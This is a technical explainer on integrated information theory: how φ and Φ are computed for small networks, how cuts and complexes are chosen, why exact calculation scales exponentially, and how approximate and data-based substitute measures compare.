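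| Connections cut | Probability of 11 after the cut | Loss (ibits) | Loss per connection (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.375 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| B to A | 0.375 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.658 | 0.329 |

For each cut, the analyst calculates the loss on the cause side and on the effect side and keeps the smaller. The two are equal here.

#### Choosing the cut

The minimum partition is the cut with the lowest loss per severed connection, counting every connection that could run in the severed directions, even those the network lacks. *System Integrated Information* proves that this count is also the largest loss, in ibits, that the cut could cause in any system of binary units, so dividing by it gives the loss as a share of the possible maximum. This lets the search find a narrow bridge between two large groups.

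All three cuts of the loop tie at 0.329 ibits per connection. Under the 2023 rule, ties go to the cut with the largest total loss, so the minimum partition severs both connections and the loss is 0.658 ibits. Under Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 rule, ties went to the cut with the smallest total loss, which would halve the result here to 0.329 ibits.

The theory's choices are based on two principles about existence. The first is that "nothing exists more than the least it exists", which is the reason for using the weakest cut and the smaller of the cause and effect values. The second is that "what exists is what exists the most", which is the reason for selecting the strongest cause and effect states. Albantakis and colleagues apply the second principle to tied cuts. But the tie arises in the search for the weakest cut, so the first principle seems at least as natural. The loop's φ depends on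 which one applies.

#### Reporting the total loss

The correction for size affects only the choice of cut. The reported value is the total loss from that cut, which needn't be the smallest total. In a ring of three units with 75% reliable copying, cutting all the inputs to one unit severs one actual connection out of two possible ones. This loses 0.247 ibits, or 0.123 per possible connection. Another cut severs five of the six possible connections, including two of the three in the ring. It loses 0.494 ibits but only 0.099 per possible connection, so it is the minimum partition. The ring's φ is therefore 0.494 ibits, twice the loss from the first cut. A slight change in connection strengths can change which cut is chosen and make the reported total jump.

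#### The upper limit

Since the 2026 refinement, φ can't exceed the system's intrinsic information, which is the smallest of four numbers. Two are the values of the selected cause and effect states, which Mayner and colleagues now call intrinsic specification. The other two are the intrinsic differentiation of each state, which is −log₂ p. On the effect side, p is again the probability of the selected state, and on the cause side it is the probability of the selected previous state.

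For the loop, specification is 0.658 ibits and differentiation is −log₂ 0.5625, or 0.830 ibits. Neither is below the loss from the cut, so φ remains 0.658 ibits. If copying were perfect, the present state would lead to 11 with certainty. Cutting both connections would lose 2 ibits, but differentiation would be −log₂ 1, or zero, so φ would be zero.

The table compares the measures on this loop, assuming for C_N that all four joint states are equally likely.

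| Measure | Perfect copying | 75% reliable copying |
|---|---|---|
| C_N | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Effective information, both directions (2004) | 2 bits | 0.38 bits |
| φ, 2008 version | 2 bits | 0.38 bits |
| φ, 2023 version | 2 ibits | 0.66 ibits |
| φ, 2026 refinement | 0 ibits | 0.66 ibits |

### Where differentiation enters

In the older versions of integrated information, differentiation is reflected in the number of alternatives that a state rules out. A system of n binary units has 2ⁿ possible states, so a state with only one possible predecessor gives n bits. The 2023 version also depends on the number of alternatives, inside its logarithm. If a present state leads with certainty to an effect state that no other state produces, q is 1/2ⁿ, so each additional unit adds 1 ibit.

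A system gets this full amount only if different states lead to different outcomes. *System Integrated Information* describes four deterministic units that each compute a different function, which gives the system 4 ibits of intrinsic information for the cause and 4 for the effect. If one unit instead computes the same function as another, the system loses some of its distinct outcomes, and the values fall to 1.5 ibits for the cause and 3 for the effect. Noise also reduces the values. If one of the original units has a 40% chance of error, both fall to just under 2 ibits.

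By 2023, noise could only reduce specification. Mayner and colleagues argue that a system without noise has a different problem. Their example is a single unit that always keeps its current state. An experimenter can set it to on and then to off, and see that it stays where it was set each time. Left to itself, however, a unit that is on will stay on and must have been on before, so it has no alternative states. The theory requires cause–effect power to exist from the system's own perspective, and on this view the unit has no such power.

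If the unit keeps its state with probability p, specification is p log₂(2p), which rises from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0.5 to 1. Differentiation is −log₂ p, which falls from 1 to 0 over the same range. The smaller of the two peaks where they meet, at p = 0.744, where φ is 0.427 ibits. The value for the two-unit loop also peaks at an intermediate reliability, reaching 0.747 ibits when copying is about 77% reliable.

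Intrinsic differentiation is a narrower idea than the number of distinct states a system has. A thousand units with perfect memory have 2^1,000 possible states but no intrinsic differentiation, because each state has only one possible successor. Intrinsic differentiation is −log₂ p for the selected state alone, whereas entropy averages −log₂ p over all possible outcomes.

The limit changes some published results substantially. Albantakis and colleagues report a φ of 1.74 ibits for a ring of six units that copy one another with about 98% reliability. By Tanabe's formula, the same ring scores about 0.16 ibits, because its next state is almost certain. Tanabe proves that no ring of this kind can exceed 1 ibit, however many units it has. The maximum rises from 0.747 ibits for two units to 0.943 for ten and keeps approaching 1. To reach the maximum, each unit has to copy almost perfectly, but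 the probability that all units copy correctly at the same step has to stay close to one half.

Mayner and colleagues do not think this rules out reliable physical systems, because alternatives can also come from describing a system at a coarser scale. Many detailed patterns of activity can correspond to the same state of a group of neurons, so the group's present state may not determine its next one, even if the neurons are nearly deterministic.

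### Choosing a complex

To find which units form a whole, the analyst calculates φ for every possible set, including single units. A single unit can't be divided, so its φ is its intrinsic information. The set with the highest φ is a complex. If overlapping sets tie for the highest value, none of them qualifies, and the analyst moves on to the next best set. After finding a complex, the analyst excludes every set that overlaps it and repeats the search among the remaining units.

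Before this rule, in the 2004 and 2008 versions, complexes could overlap, so a small complex with a high value could lie inside a larger one with a lower value. The current rule allows only one of them, even if both are clearly integrated. In one six-unit network from Albantakis and colleagues, all six units together have a φ of 0.15 ibits, but four of them together have 0.27, so those four are the complex and the whole network is not.

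A worked example in *System Integrated Information* shows how the boundaries arise. Five of its eight units have strong connections that run in a ring, and weaker connections among themselves. Two others are strongly connected to each other, and the last is strongly connected to itself. All the connections between these groups are weak. Under the 2023 rules, the search finds three complexes:

- the unit that drives itself, with a φ of 0.49 ibits;
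- the ring of five, with 0.12 ibits;
- the pair, which is noisier than the rest, with 0.06 ibits.

If the analyst builds up the ring one unit at a time, φ stays low until the fifth unit is included, because until then cutting the inputs to the most recently added unit avoids all the strong connections. The fifth unit closes the ring, so no cut can avoid them all. Adding any unit from outside the ring makes such a cut possible again.

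The unit on its own has four times the φ of the ring of five, so a high φ doesn't necessarily mean a large or elaborate system.

The same search includes the choice of units. In principle, the analyst should compare neurons with groups of neurons, and milliseconds with longer steps, and use the scale that gives the highest φ. Mayner and colleagues re-examine a pair of noisy units, each of which is likely to be on at the next step only if both are on now. They compare the pair with a single larger unit that counts as on when both are on. In the original analysis, with a 5% chance of error, the larger unit had the higher φ. Under the 2026 refinement, the larger unit has the higher φ only if the chance of error is above 9.6%, so at 5% the pair now has the higher φ.

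### From φ to Φ

φ shows whether a set of units holds together, but not how its internal parts are organised. Barrett and colleagues list two further outputs of the current calculation, the cause–effect structure of a complex and its Φ. Φ covers subsets of every size, as C_N does, but it adds up their values instead of averaging them, and only within a complex.

For every subset of the complex, from single units to the whole, the analyst finds the group of units whose previous state the subset most irreducibly constrains and the group whose next state it most irreducibly constrains. A constraint's irreducibility is again the amount that a minimum partition would remove, this time a partition of the links between the subset and the group. The subset's own φ is the smaller of the two values, one for its cause (the previous state) and one for its effect (the next state). The subset contributes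 a distinction if its φ is above zero and its cause and effect agree with the states selected for the whole complex.

A relation exists where the causes or effects of distinctions include the same unit in the same state. To calculate its value, the analyst divides each distinction's φ equally among the units in its cause and effect, multiplies that share by the number of units the distinctions have in common, and takes the lowest result across the distinctions. Φ is the sum of the values of all distinctions and relations.

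In the loop, A and B copy each other, so the cause and effect of A both lie in B. With 75% reliable copying, this distinction has a value of 0.75 × log₂ 1.5, or 0.439 ibits. B has an identical distinction whose cause and effect lie in A. The two units together add nothing more, because separating them changes no probability. Each distinction's cause and effect are the same unit in the same state, which counts as a relation of the distinction with itself and adds another 0.439 ibits for each. The loop's Φ is therefore 4 × 0.439, or about 1.75 ibits, compared with a φ of 0.66.

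The same arithmetic accounts for the ring of six, whose Φ Albantakis and colleagues report as 7.65 ibits. Each unit has a distinction worth 0.956 ibits, with its cause in the unit before it and its effect in the unit after it. The distinctions of units two places apart overlap on the unit between them, so six relations are possible, each worth half as much as a distinction. In the example, one unit is on and the rest are off, and for two of the six shared units the distinctions specify opposite states, which rules out those two relations. The six distinctions and four remaining relations add up to 7.65 ibits.

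Albantakis and colleagues also describe a "specialised lattice" of six units, with varied connections whose inputs and outputs partly overlap. It has 27 of the 63 possible distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations. Its Φ is 11,452 ibits, about 1,500 times that of the ring. Most of the difference comes from the number of relations. Any group of distinctions may form a relation, so six distinctions can form at most 63 relations, while 27 can form up to about 134 million. Φ therefore increases far more steeply than φ with overlap among many subsets, and a thousandfold difference in Φ doesn't reflect a similar difference in the strength of connections.

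Two systems can also have the same φ but different Φ. Albantakis and colleagues built three circuits, each with three internal units, that count eight coins and then open a gate. The circuits pass through equivalent sequences of internal states, but their units interact differently. In the state after the first coin, two of the circuits have a φ of 2 ibits, but one has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and the other 3.64. The third has a φ of zero because one of its units influences the other two but neither influences it. These are 2023 values; under the 2026 refinement, all three circuits have a φ of zero because they are deterministic.

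## Why can the exact values be computed only for very small networks?

Most of the systems analysed so far have had between two and eight units. An exact calculation has to cover every state of the system, every way of cutting it, every set of units that might form a complex and, in some versions, every subset of those sets. Each of these counts grows exponentially with the size of the system, and the amount of computation depends on their product.

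### Counting states

The transition table for n binary units has 2ⁿ rows, one for each state. Because the units update independently, the table needs only one column per unit, showing the probability that the unit will be on next, rather than 2ⁿ columns. For 20 units, this reduces the table from 1.1 trillion entries to 21 million. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program of the same name stores the table in this form.

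Every additional unit still doubles the number of rows. Thirty units need about a billion rows, and the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, treated as simple on/off units, would need about 8 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Measuring each row takes at least one experiment, or many if the units are noisy.

Computing C_N exactly requires a joint distribution over the same 2ⁿ states and the entropy of every subset of units, but both requirements can be avoided. Under the Gaussian assumption, a covariance matrix replaces the joint distribution, and for 144 units it contains only 10,440 different numbers. Because C_N is built from averages, an analyst can estimate them from a few thousand random subsets of each size. Random sampling is little help with integrated information, which depends on a minimum, because the sample will probably miss the cut that gives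 that minimum.

### Counting cuts

A network of n units can be divided into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 7 for four units, 511 for ten and about 10⁴³ for 144. If an analyst tested a million random bipartitions of a 144-unit network, the chance of including the weakest one would be about 1 in 10³⁷.

The current theory also allows more than two groups and cuts in a single direction. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives 150 directed cuts for four units and 1,061 for five. Of the 150, 14 remove every connection between groups, one for each way of dividing four units into two or more groups. The other 136 leave some influence intact. A group that loses only its inputs can still send signals to a group that loses only its outputs, so the number of cuts depends on which groups lose inputs, outputs or both. The same counting rule gives the other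 figures in the last column.

| Units | Divisions into two groups | Divisions into two or more groups | Directed cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 22 |
| 4 | 7 | 14 | 150 |
| 5 | 15 | 51 | 1,061 |
| 10 | 511 | 115,974 | about 40 million |

Published counts of the same system's partitions can differ enormously depending on which kinds of partition they include. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, give about 4.8 × 10⁴⁵⁷ partitions for the neurons of *C. elegans* and call the calculation "an absurd task". Their figure includes divisions into any number of groups. The worm has about 4 × 10⁹⁰ bipartitions, which is still far too many to evaluate.

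### Counting candidate sets and their subsets

To find a complex, the analyst has to repeat the search for the weakest cut in every set of units. Five units have 26 sets of two or more, with 2,061 directed cuts in total. Ten units have 1,013 such sets and about 117 million cuts. A computer can check that many, but it is a lot of computation for a single state of a small network.

The 2014 version requires much more computation. Its Φ, a single value for the whole system, measures how much a cut changes the system's entire structure of causes and effects, so the program must work out that structure again after each cut. To do this, it has to test, for every subset of units, every group whose previous or next state the subset might constrain, and every way of splitting the subset and the group into two parts.

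The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. A unit may be outside the candidate set. If it is inside, it is on one of two sides of the system cut. It is also either outside the subset under examination or in one of its two parts, and it has the same three options for the group that the subset constrains. Each unit therefore has 1 + 2 × 3 × 3 = 19 possible roles, so n units have roughly 19ⁿ combinations, or about 2.5 million for five units and 6 trillion for ten.

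Each combination also requires a comparison between two probability distributions, which takes longer when they cover more units. By default, the 2014 version compares them using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. For a group of n units, the general method takes time proportional to n2³ⁿ. PyPhi avoids this method for effects, because the units are independent and it can add up their separate distances, but still uses it for causes.

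Mayner and colleagues report that the program's total running time grows at most in proportion to n × 53ⁿ, where n is the number of units. At that rate, going from five units to ten multiplies the running time by 2 × 53⁵, or about 8 × 10⁸, so a calculation that took one second would take about 26 years.

Their measured times grow more slowly than this, but still very fast. They tested noisy majority gates, each connected in both directions to its neighbours in a ring. With 32 processor cores, three gates took about 1 second, five took 16 seconds and seven took 2.75 hours. Going from five gates to seven multiplied the time by about 600, whereas the formula allows for nearly 4,000. At the measured rate, ten gates would take almost five years.

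Mayner and colleagues nevertheless give 10 to 12 units as the practical limit, because the time depends heavily on the wiring. If some part of a candidate set receives nothing from the rest, or sends nothing to it, Φ is zero and the program skips the set. It also skips many subsets in sparsely connected networks. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) reports that the largest systems under study had 20 to 30 binary units, but that those with more than about a dozen required special assumptions about the system.

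In the 2023 version, φ depends only on the cause and effect states of the whole candidate set, so computing it no longer requires the nested search. The new Φ still depends on every distinction and relation, and the 63 possible distinctions of six units could form about 9 × 10¹⁸ relations. The analyst can add up the relations' values without listing them, because each value is a sum of equal contributions, one for each shared unit. Each contribution equals the lowest share of φ per unit among the relation's distinctions. For each unit in a given state, the analyst can sort the distinctions that include it by their share. A distinction with m others above it has the lowest share in 2ᵐ − 1 groups of two or more, so multiplying its share by 2ᵐ − 1 gives the unit's total contribution to those relations.

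Each of these counts covers only one choice of units and time step, and the analyst would have to repeat the whole calculation for every alternative.

### An exact search that avoids most of the cuts

A problem with a huge number of possibilities isn't necessarily hard, because a clever method may not need to examine them all. Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, give such a method for the case where the loss from a bipartition is the mutual information between its two groups. It finds the weakest bipartition in a number of steps that grows only as n³.

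The method works because mutual information is submodular. A function f that assigns a number to every set of units is submodular if

f(S ∪ {u}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {u}) − f(T)

whenever S is contained in T and u is a unit outside T. In other words, adding a unit to a small set raises the value at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Entropy behaves this way. A unit that copies another adds 1 bit to an empty set but nothing to a set that already includes its twin. Hidaka and Oizumi show that the mutual information between a set and the rest of the system inherits the property from entropy. It is also symmetric, since a set and its complement describe the same split.

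For functions that are both submodular and symmetric, Maurice Queyranne published a fast minimisation algorithm in 1998. For mutual information, it works as follows:

1. Start with any unit, and keep adding the unit that shares the most information with those already chosen, until none are left.
2. Take the last two units added. Of all the splits that separate them, the weakest is the one that cuts off the final unit by itself. Record its value.
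3. Any weaker split must keep those two units together, so merge them and treat them as one unit.
4. Repeat until only two merged units remain, record the split between them, and choose the lowest recorded value.

For the two independent copied pairs (A with A′, and B with B′), the algorithm starts from A and adds A′, because the two share 1 bit, then B and B′. It records 1 bit for cutting off B′ and merges B with B′. In the next round the merged pair comes last, and cutting it off gives 0 bits. The final round gives 1 bit for cutting off A. The lowest value is 0, for the split between the pairs. The algorithm has recorded three of the seven possible splits.

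Hidaka and Oizumi's search saves much more time in large systems. With artificial Gaussian data, it took about 1 second for 40 units, whereas they estimated that trying every bipartition would take 123 days. For 1,000 units, it took 2.7 hours. The results of the two searches agreed for systems of up to 16 units, where they could run both.

The partitions the search finds can also reflect real structure. In another test, Hidaka and Oizumi simulated a chain of 30 oscillators and weakened the link between the 20th and the 21st. The weaker they made the link, the more often the search split the chain there.

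### Does the search work for other measures?

Measures closer to integrated information are generally not submodular, so Queyranne's algorithm might miss their weakest cut. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2018) tested how often that happens with two substitutes for integrated information designed for recorded data. Stochastic interaction measures how much worse the present can be predicted from the parts' separate pasts than from the whole system's past. Geometric integrated information measures the effect of removing only the influences that pass between the parts over time.

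The algorithm was tested on random networks of 14 units, 100 for each of four settings, by comparing its answer with the best of all 8,191 bipartitions. For stochastic interaction, the algorithm was right every time. For geometric integrated information, it was always right in networks with random connections, and right about 97% of the time in networks made of two unconnected halves. When it was wrong, it picked the second- or third-weakest cut.

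All of the errors occurred in networks of two unconnected halves, whose correct value is zero. The algorithm cut off a single unit instead of separating the halves, so it returned a small positive value for a system that wasn't a single whole. Kitazono and colleagues conclude that such small errors wouldn't matter in practice, but they matter for anyone who wants to know whether a network is unified at all, even if they are rare.

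Larger networks have too many cuts to check exhaustively, so Kitazono and colleagues compared Queyranne's algorithm with a guided random search. The search moves one unit at a time across the cut and favours moves that lower the value. It runs several copies with different tolerances for moves that raise the value, which helps it escape from cuts that are only locally the weakest. The two methods agreed on every network tested, up to 50 units for stochastic interaction and 20 for geometric integrated information. For 50 units, Queyranne's algorithm needed 41,699 evaluations, while the random search needed roughly 300,000 to meet its stopping rule. The random search had usually found the answer within 10,000 evaluations, but the method provides no way to confirm that a cut is the weakest.

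The algorithm did equally well on recordings from a monkey's cortex. It found the weakest cut in all 100 random selections of 14 signals, for both measures. The researchers tested only stochastic interaction on all 64 signals, and its result matched that of the random search in each of 15 one-minute segments.

These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that the algorithm will work on other kinds of networks, because all of the tests, including those on the monkey's brain, assumed Gaussian activity. Kitazono and colleagues recommend checking the algorithm on each new dataset, first against an exhaustive search on small random subsets and then against the random search on larger ones.

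### Correcting for size makes the search harder

Hidaka and Oizumi's fast search finds the cut with the smallest total loss, but the theory normally corrects for size before choosing a cut. *Measuring Integrated Information* notes that the search therefore doesn't apply to measures that include this correction.

Mutual information divided by the number of units in the smaller group is not always submodular. In a network of four copies of one bit, every split has a mutual information of 1 bit, so the divided value is 1 for a single unit, 0.5 for a pair and 1 for three units. Adding a second unit to the set lowers the value by 0.5, and adding a third raises it by 0.5. With a submodular function, adding a unit later can't raise the value more than adding the same unit earlier would have. Since the units here are interchangeable, adding the third unit earlier would have lowered the value by 0.5.

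The correction can turn an easy problem into one that is provably hard. Suppose that the correlations in a Gaussian system are all either zero or equal to the same very small number. The mutual information across a split is then almost exactly proportional to the number of correlated pairs that the split separates. Finding the split that separates the fewest is the minimum-cut problem on a graph, which fast algorithms can solve. Dividing that count by the number of pairs that the split could have separated gives the sparsest-cut problem, which is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for every case of it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known after decades of research.

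The current φ uses a similar correction, dividing the loss by the number of possible connections in the severed directions. A fast exact method for φ therefore seems unlikely, but the similarity doesn't prove this, because φ measures loss differently and uses directed cuts.

### What is known about hardness

The O(n53ⁿ) figure describes only one program, and a faster one might exist. Neither Mayner and colleagues nor Kitazono and colleagues prove that the theory's own φ or Φ is hard to compute.

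Any such proof would have to specify how the network is described, because computer scientists judge an algorithm's speed by comparing its running time with the length of its input. A complete transition table has 2ⁿ rows, so the input is already exponentially long. Since 53 is less than 2⁶, 53ⁿ is less than the sixth power of the number of rows. By this standard, PyPhi runs in polynomial time for the 2014 version, which theorists usually call efficient, but the length of the table still makes large networks impractical.

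A network can be described compactly by a wiring diagram and a rule for each gate. If a gate's rule can be a long logical formula, even finding out whether one unit can ever affect another is NP-hard. Suppose a unit turns on when B is on and a formula in many other variables is true. B can affect the unit only if some setting of those variables makes the formula true, and deciding whether such a setting exists is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. An exact analysis can therefore run into hard problems before it makes any cuts. This doesn't settle how hard φ is to compute for networks of simple gates with only a few inputs each.

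### Finding the complex

Even with a fast way to find the weakest cut, the analyst has to choose among the 2ⁿ − 1 sets of units in a network of n units. A network of 40 units has about a trillion such sets, so checking one per second would take about 35,000 years. Kitazono and colleagues could not express this choice as the minimisation of a submodular function, so Queyranne's algorithm doesn't help with it.

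A different argument avoids this problem when mutual information isn't corrected for size. Suppose the weakest split of the whole system has a mutual information of 0.2 bits. Any smaller set with units on both sides of that split can be divided along the same line, and its two parts can't share more than 0.2 bits because they are contained in the two sides. A set whose weakest split has more than 0.2 bits must therefore lie entirely on one side. The analyst can split each side again and repeat, which takes at most n − 1 splits for a system of n units.

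The argument fails for φ. Removing units from a candidate set turns them into background, which changes the transition probabilities of the remaining units. It also changes the correction for size. A smaller set can therefore have a higher φ than the larger one, even if it has units on both sides of the larger set's weakest cut.

### Using one partition instead of searching

The cheapest shortcut is to choose a partition in advance. One option is the atomic partition, which puts every unit in a group of its own. There is only one such partition, whatever the size of the network. Schossau and colleagues used it to guide the simulated evolution of small controllers, because they had to repeat the calculation for every controller in every generation. They found the exact value cumbersome at 16 units and essentially infeasible above 24. Their substitute is

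Σ H(Xᵢ | Xᵢ′) − H(X | X′),

where X is the present state of the whole network, X′ is its next state, and Xᵢ and Xᵢ′ are the present and next states of unit i. It compares how uncertain the present remains when one knows each unit's next state separately with how uncertain it remains when one knows the next state of the whole.

Schossau and colleagues call using the atomic partition a very good approximation. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) points out that this partition tends to maximise the loss rather than minimise it, as the measure requires, and so overestimates integration. The error can be as large as the estimate itself. In Balduzzi and Tononi's example of two unconnected pairs, each unit copies its partner, so its next state gives no information about its own present state. The atomic partition therefore gives 4 − 0 = 4 bits, the highest possible value, although the minimum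 is zero.

Such a measure may still rank similar networks correctly, which is enough for an evolutionary search, but it can't show that a network is a single whole.

Toker and Sommer (2016), in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, propose the "maximum modularity partition", which groups strongly linked units together and leaves as few strong links as possible between groups. In a detection task on simulated data, they found that both this partition and the atomic partition gave reliable results quickly, even in relatively large networks.

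Kitazono and colleagues describe a related method by Toker and Sommer that tests only a small set of partitions. It proposes them using spectral clustering, which finds groups from the main patterns in a matrix of correlations. It then calculates geometric integrated information for each partition and keeps the lowest value. However, correlation and causal influence can differ, so the proposals may not include the partition with the weakest causal influence between its parts. If they don't, the method overestimates the minimum.

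### How accurate are the shortcuts for exact Φ?

Nilsen and colleagues tested several shortcuts against exact values of the 2014 Φ. They generated 2,032 random networks, with 61,224 states in total. Each network had three to six deterministic units, and each unit turned on if its excitatory inputs outnumbered its inhibitory ones. The table shows how closely each shortcut correlated with the exact value, both for individual states and for each network's highest value in any state.

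| Shortcut | Correlation for individual states | Correlation for highest values |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only cuts that separate one unit from the rest | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Ignore causes and effects that appear only after a cut | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Assume that the complex is the whole network | 0.936 | 0.977 |
| Assume that it is the whole network minus units that can't belong | 0.955 | 0.987 |
| Calculate five random states instead of all of them | – | 0.859 |

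The first result looks better than it is because the test used small networks, where the shortcut covers a larger share of the cuts. For n units, the shortcut tests 2n cuts, while the 2014 version has 2ⁿ − 2. Both numbers are 6 for three units, so the shortcut omits nothing. It tests 8 of 14 cuts for four units and 12 of 62 for six, but only 40 of about a million for 20. A network of 20 units could easily have its weakest cut between two large groups, and the test on small networks gives little indication of how often that would happen. Like every search that omits cuts, this one can overestimate Φ but never underestimate it.

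The second shortcut can give a value that is too high or too low, because it ignores cases where a cut makes a reducible subset of units irreducible. Mayner and colleagues say such cases are rare in many kinds of system, which fits the high correlation.

The bigger problem is that the accurate shortcuts save too little time. For the ring of seven majority gates, testing only single-unit cuts reduced the time by a factor of about four, from 2.75 hours to 38 minutes. Adding one more gate would multiply the time by about 25 at the measured rate, so the saving is too small to offset even one extra gate. Nilsen and colleagues likewise conclude that the shortcuts allow only a marginal increase in network size.

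Substitutes that take much less computation are less accurate. One is the number of states that a network can reach from at least one state, including the same state. This number had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the network's highest Φ. But many of the networks had a highest Φ of exactly 0, because they were reducible, or exactly 1, which typically meant a simple loop. Without those networks, the correlation fell to 0.70. Networks with few reachable states reliably had a low Φ, while those with many could have almost any value. Counting reachable states takes less time than computing Φ, but it still requires the complete transition table.

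### Changing the measure to need fewer cuts

*Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) suggests changing the definition instead of approximating it. Its measures count only synergistic information about the system's present state. Without a correction for size, the weakest partition for a synergy measure always has two groups, because dividing the system further can't reduce the loss. *Measuring Integrated Information* had already noted this for an earlier synergy-based measure.

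Griffith estimates that the search falls from O(n!) to O(2ⁿ), and he thinks directed cuts may become unnecessary too. For ten units, that would leave 511 bipartitions instead of about 40 million directed cuts. The number still doubles with each additional unit, so the proposal would make larger networks feasible but would not remove the limit on their size. Calculating the synergy itself is practical for two or three sources of information, but methods for four or more are still under development. Two of his four measures treat each group's past and future as separate sources, so they need at least four sources even for a bipartition.

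The proposal also changes which systems score high. If two units perfectly copy each other, each unit's next state depends on only one source, so there is no synergy. The cause side of the 2023 measure, averaged over states, gives that pair 2 ibits, while Griffith's closest equivalent gives it zero.

Griffith also questions whether a search for the minimum should correct for size at all. If the aim is to find how little it takes to divide a system, cutting off one unit is a valid answer and no correction is needed. If the aim is to find the boundary between large modules, he argues that the analyst is looking for a "modular" partition, and that faster methods for finding modules already exist.

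## Which versions can be estimated from recorded activity, and do they agree?

A recording contains only the states that a system entered on its own, which usually aren't enough to determine the transition probabilities that φ requires. Researchers have proposed several substitute measures that use the recorded states. These measures often give different results, even on which of two simulated networks has more integrated information.

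### What a recording leaves out

The 2008 measure assumes that a system has a fixed list of states and that its next state depends only on its present one. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, point out that biological signals rarely meet either condition. Even with on/off units, estimating the measure from observation alone requires recording until the system has visited every state many times. For 30 units sampled 1,000 times per second, recording each state just once would take more than 12 days, even if no state repeated.

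Continuous signals raise a further difficulty because the theory weights all previous states equally, and no probability distribution gives equal weight to every value of a signal that has no upper or lower limit.

Barrett and Seth therefore weight states by how often they occur in the recording, instead of equally. This makes the measure easier to use, but it then measures what they call a process, meaning what the system actually does, rather than the system's capacity.

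If the activity is Gaussian, the analyst needs only covariances. The information that the earlier state gives about the later one is then

½ log₂(|Σ| / |Σₑ|),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the later state and Σₑ is the covariance of the errors that remain after predicting it from the earlier state. For other data, Barrett and Seth offer a version based on the errors of a linear prediction, which gives the same value as the first when the data are Gaussian.

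### Four substitutes

Let X be the whole system's state at one moment and X′ its state a fixed number of steps later. Mₖ and Mₖ′ are the states of group k at the same two moments. Each formula below gives the value for one partition. As with φ, the analyst normally looks for the weakest partition.

Barrett and Seth's measure, whole-minus-sum integrated information, is

I(X; X′) − Σ I(Mₖ; Mₖ′).

Whole-minus-sum integrated information takes the information that the whole system's present state gives about its later state and subtracts the sum of the same quantity for each group of units. The result can be negative. For example, suppose two units always hold the same value, which never changes and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The whole system's present state gives 1 bit about its later state, but so does each unit's, so the result is 1 − 2 = −1 bit.

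Stochastic interaction is the extra uncertainty about the earlier state that comes from looking at the groups separately:

Σ H(Mₖ | Mₖ′) − H(X | X′).

When every unit is its own group, stochastic interaction is the formula that Schossau and colleagues used to evolve controllers. It equals the whole-minus-sum value plus the total correlation among the groups at a single moment, which keeps it from being negative. But that correlation can arise without any influence over time. If an outside source tosses a coin at every step and sets two units to the result, their past gives no information about their future, but their stochastic interaction is 1 bit.

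Arsiwalla and Verschure (2016), in *The Global Dynamical Complexity of the Human Brain Network*, applied stochastic interaction to a map of the connections among 998 populations of neurons in the human cortex. They simulated activity on the map with a linear Gaussian model and used the atomic partition, which puts each population in its own group. The brain's wiring scored higher than a randomly rewired network at every coupling strength they could use. A score from the atomic partition doesn't rule out a weak cut somewhere in the network.

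The decoding-based measure uses a simplified model, q, in which each group's later state depends only on that group's own earlier state. The measure is the amount of information about the earlier state that an observer loses by interpreting the later state with this model:

I(X; X′) − I*, where I* is the maximum over β of Σ p(x, x′) log₂ [q(x′|x)^β / Σ p(y) q(x′|y)^β].

The outer sum covers all pairs of earlier and later states, and the inner sum covers all earlier states y. The exponent β sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities, and the analyst has to search for the value that recovers the most information. Reversing the recording in time can change the result. *Measuring Integrated Information* corrects an error in the formula first published for Gaussian data.

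Geometric integrated information is the smallest possible distance between the real system and a model without influence between groups:

the minimum over q of Σ p(x, x′) log₂ [p(x, x′) / q(x, x′)].

In these models, too, each group's later state depends only on its own earlier state, but the groups may still be correlated at the same moment. This avoids the main fault of stochastic interaction. But no general formula gives the minimum, even for Gaussian data, so the analyst has to find it numerically.

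The four measures can disagree even with only two binary units. The values below are in bits, assuming many runs from random starting states.

| System | Whole-minus-sum | Stochastic interaction | Decoding-based | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other with 75% reliability | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Both units show one bit that never changes | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both units show a new coin toss at every step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
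| The units are random, but whether they agree never changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last system, neither unit's later state depends on the earlier state of either unit. Only the relation between the two units persists. A model in which the units don't influence each other can reproduce this exactly, because it allows any correlation between them at the same moment. The geometric measure is therefore zero.

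### Six measures on the same networks

Mediano, Seth and Barrett compared these four measures and two others, integrated synergy and causal density, in *Measuring Integrated Information*. Integrated synergy is the information about the system's later state that no group provides by itself. Causal density is how much one unit's past improves the prediction of another unit, on average, beyond what the pasts of all the other units provide.

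Their simplest network has two units with graded activity. Each unit's new value is 0.4 times its own previous value, plus 0.4 times the other unit's, plus noise, part of which may be common to both units. As the shared part grows, the units behave more alike, so a measure that requires differentiation should fall.

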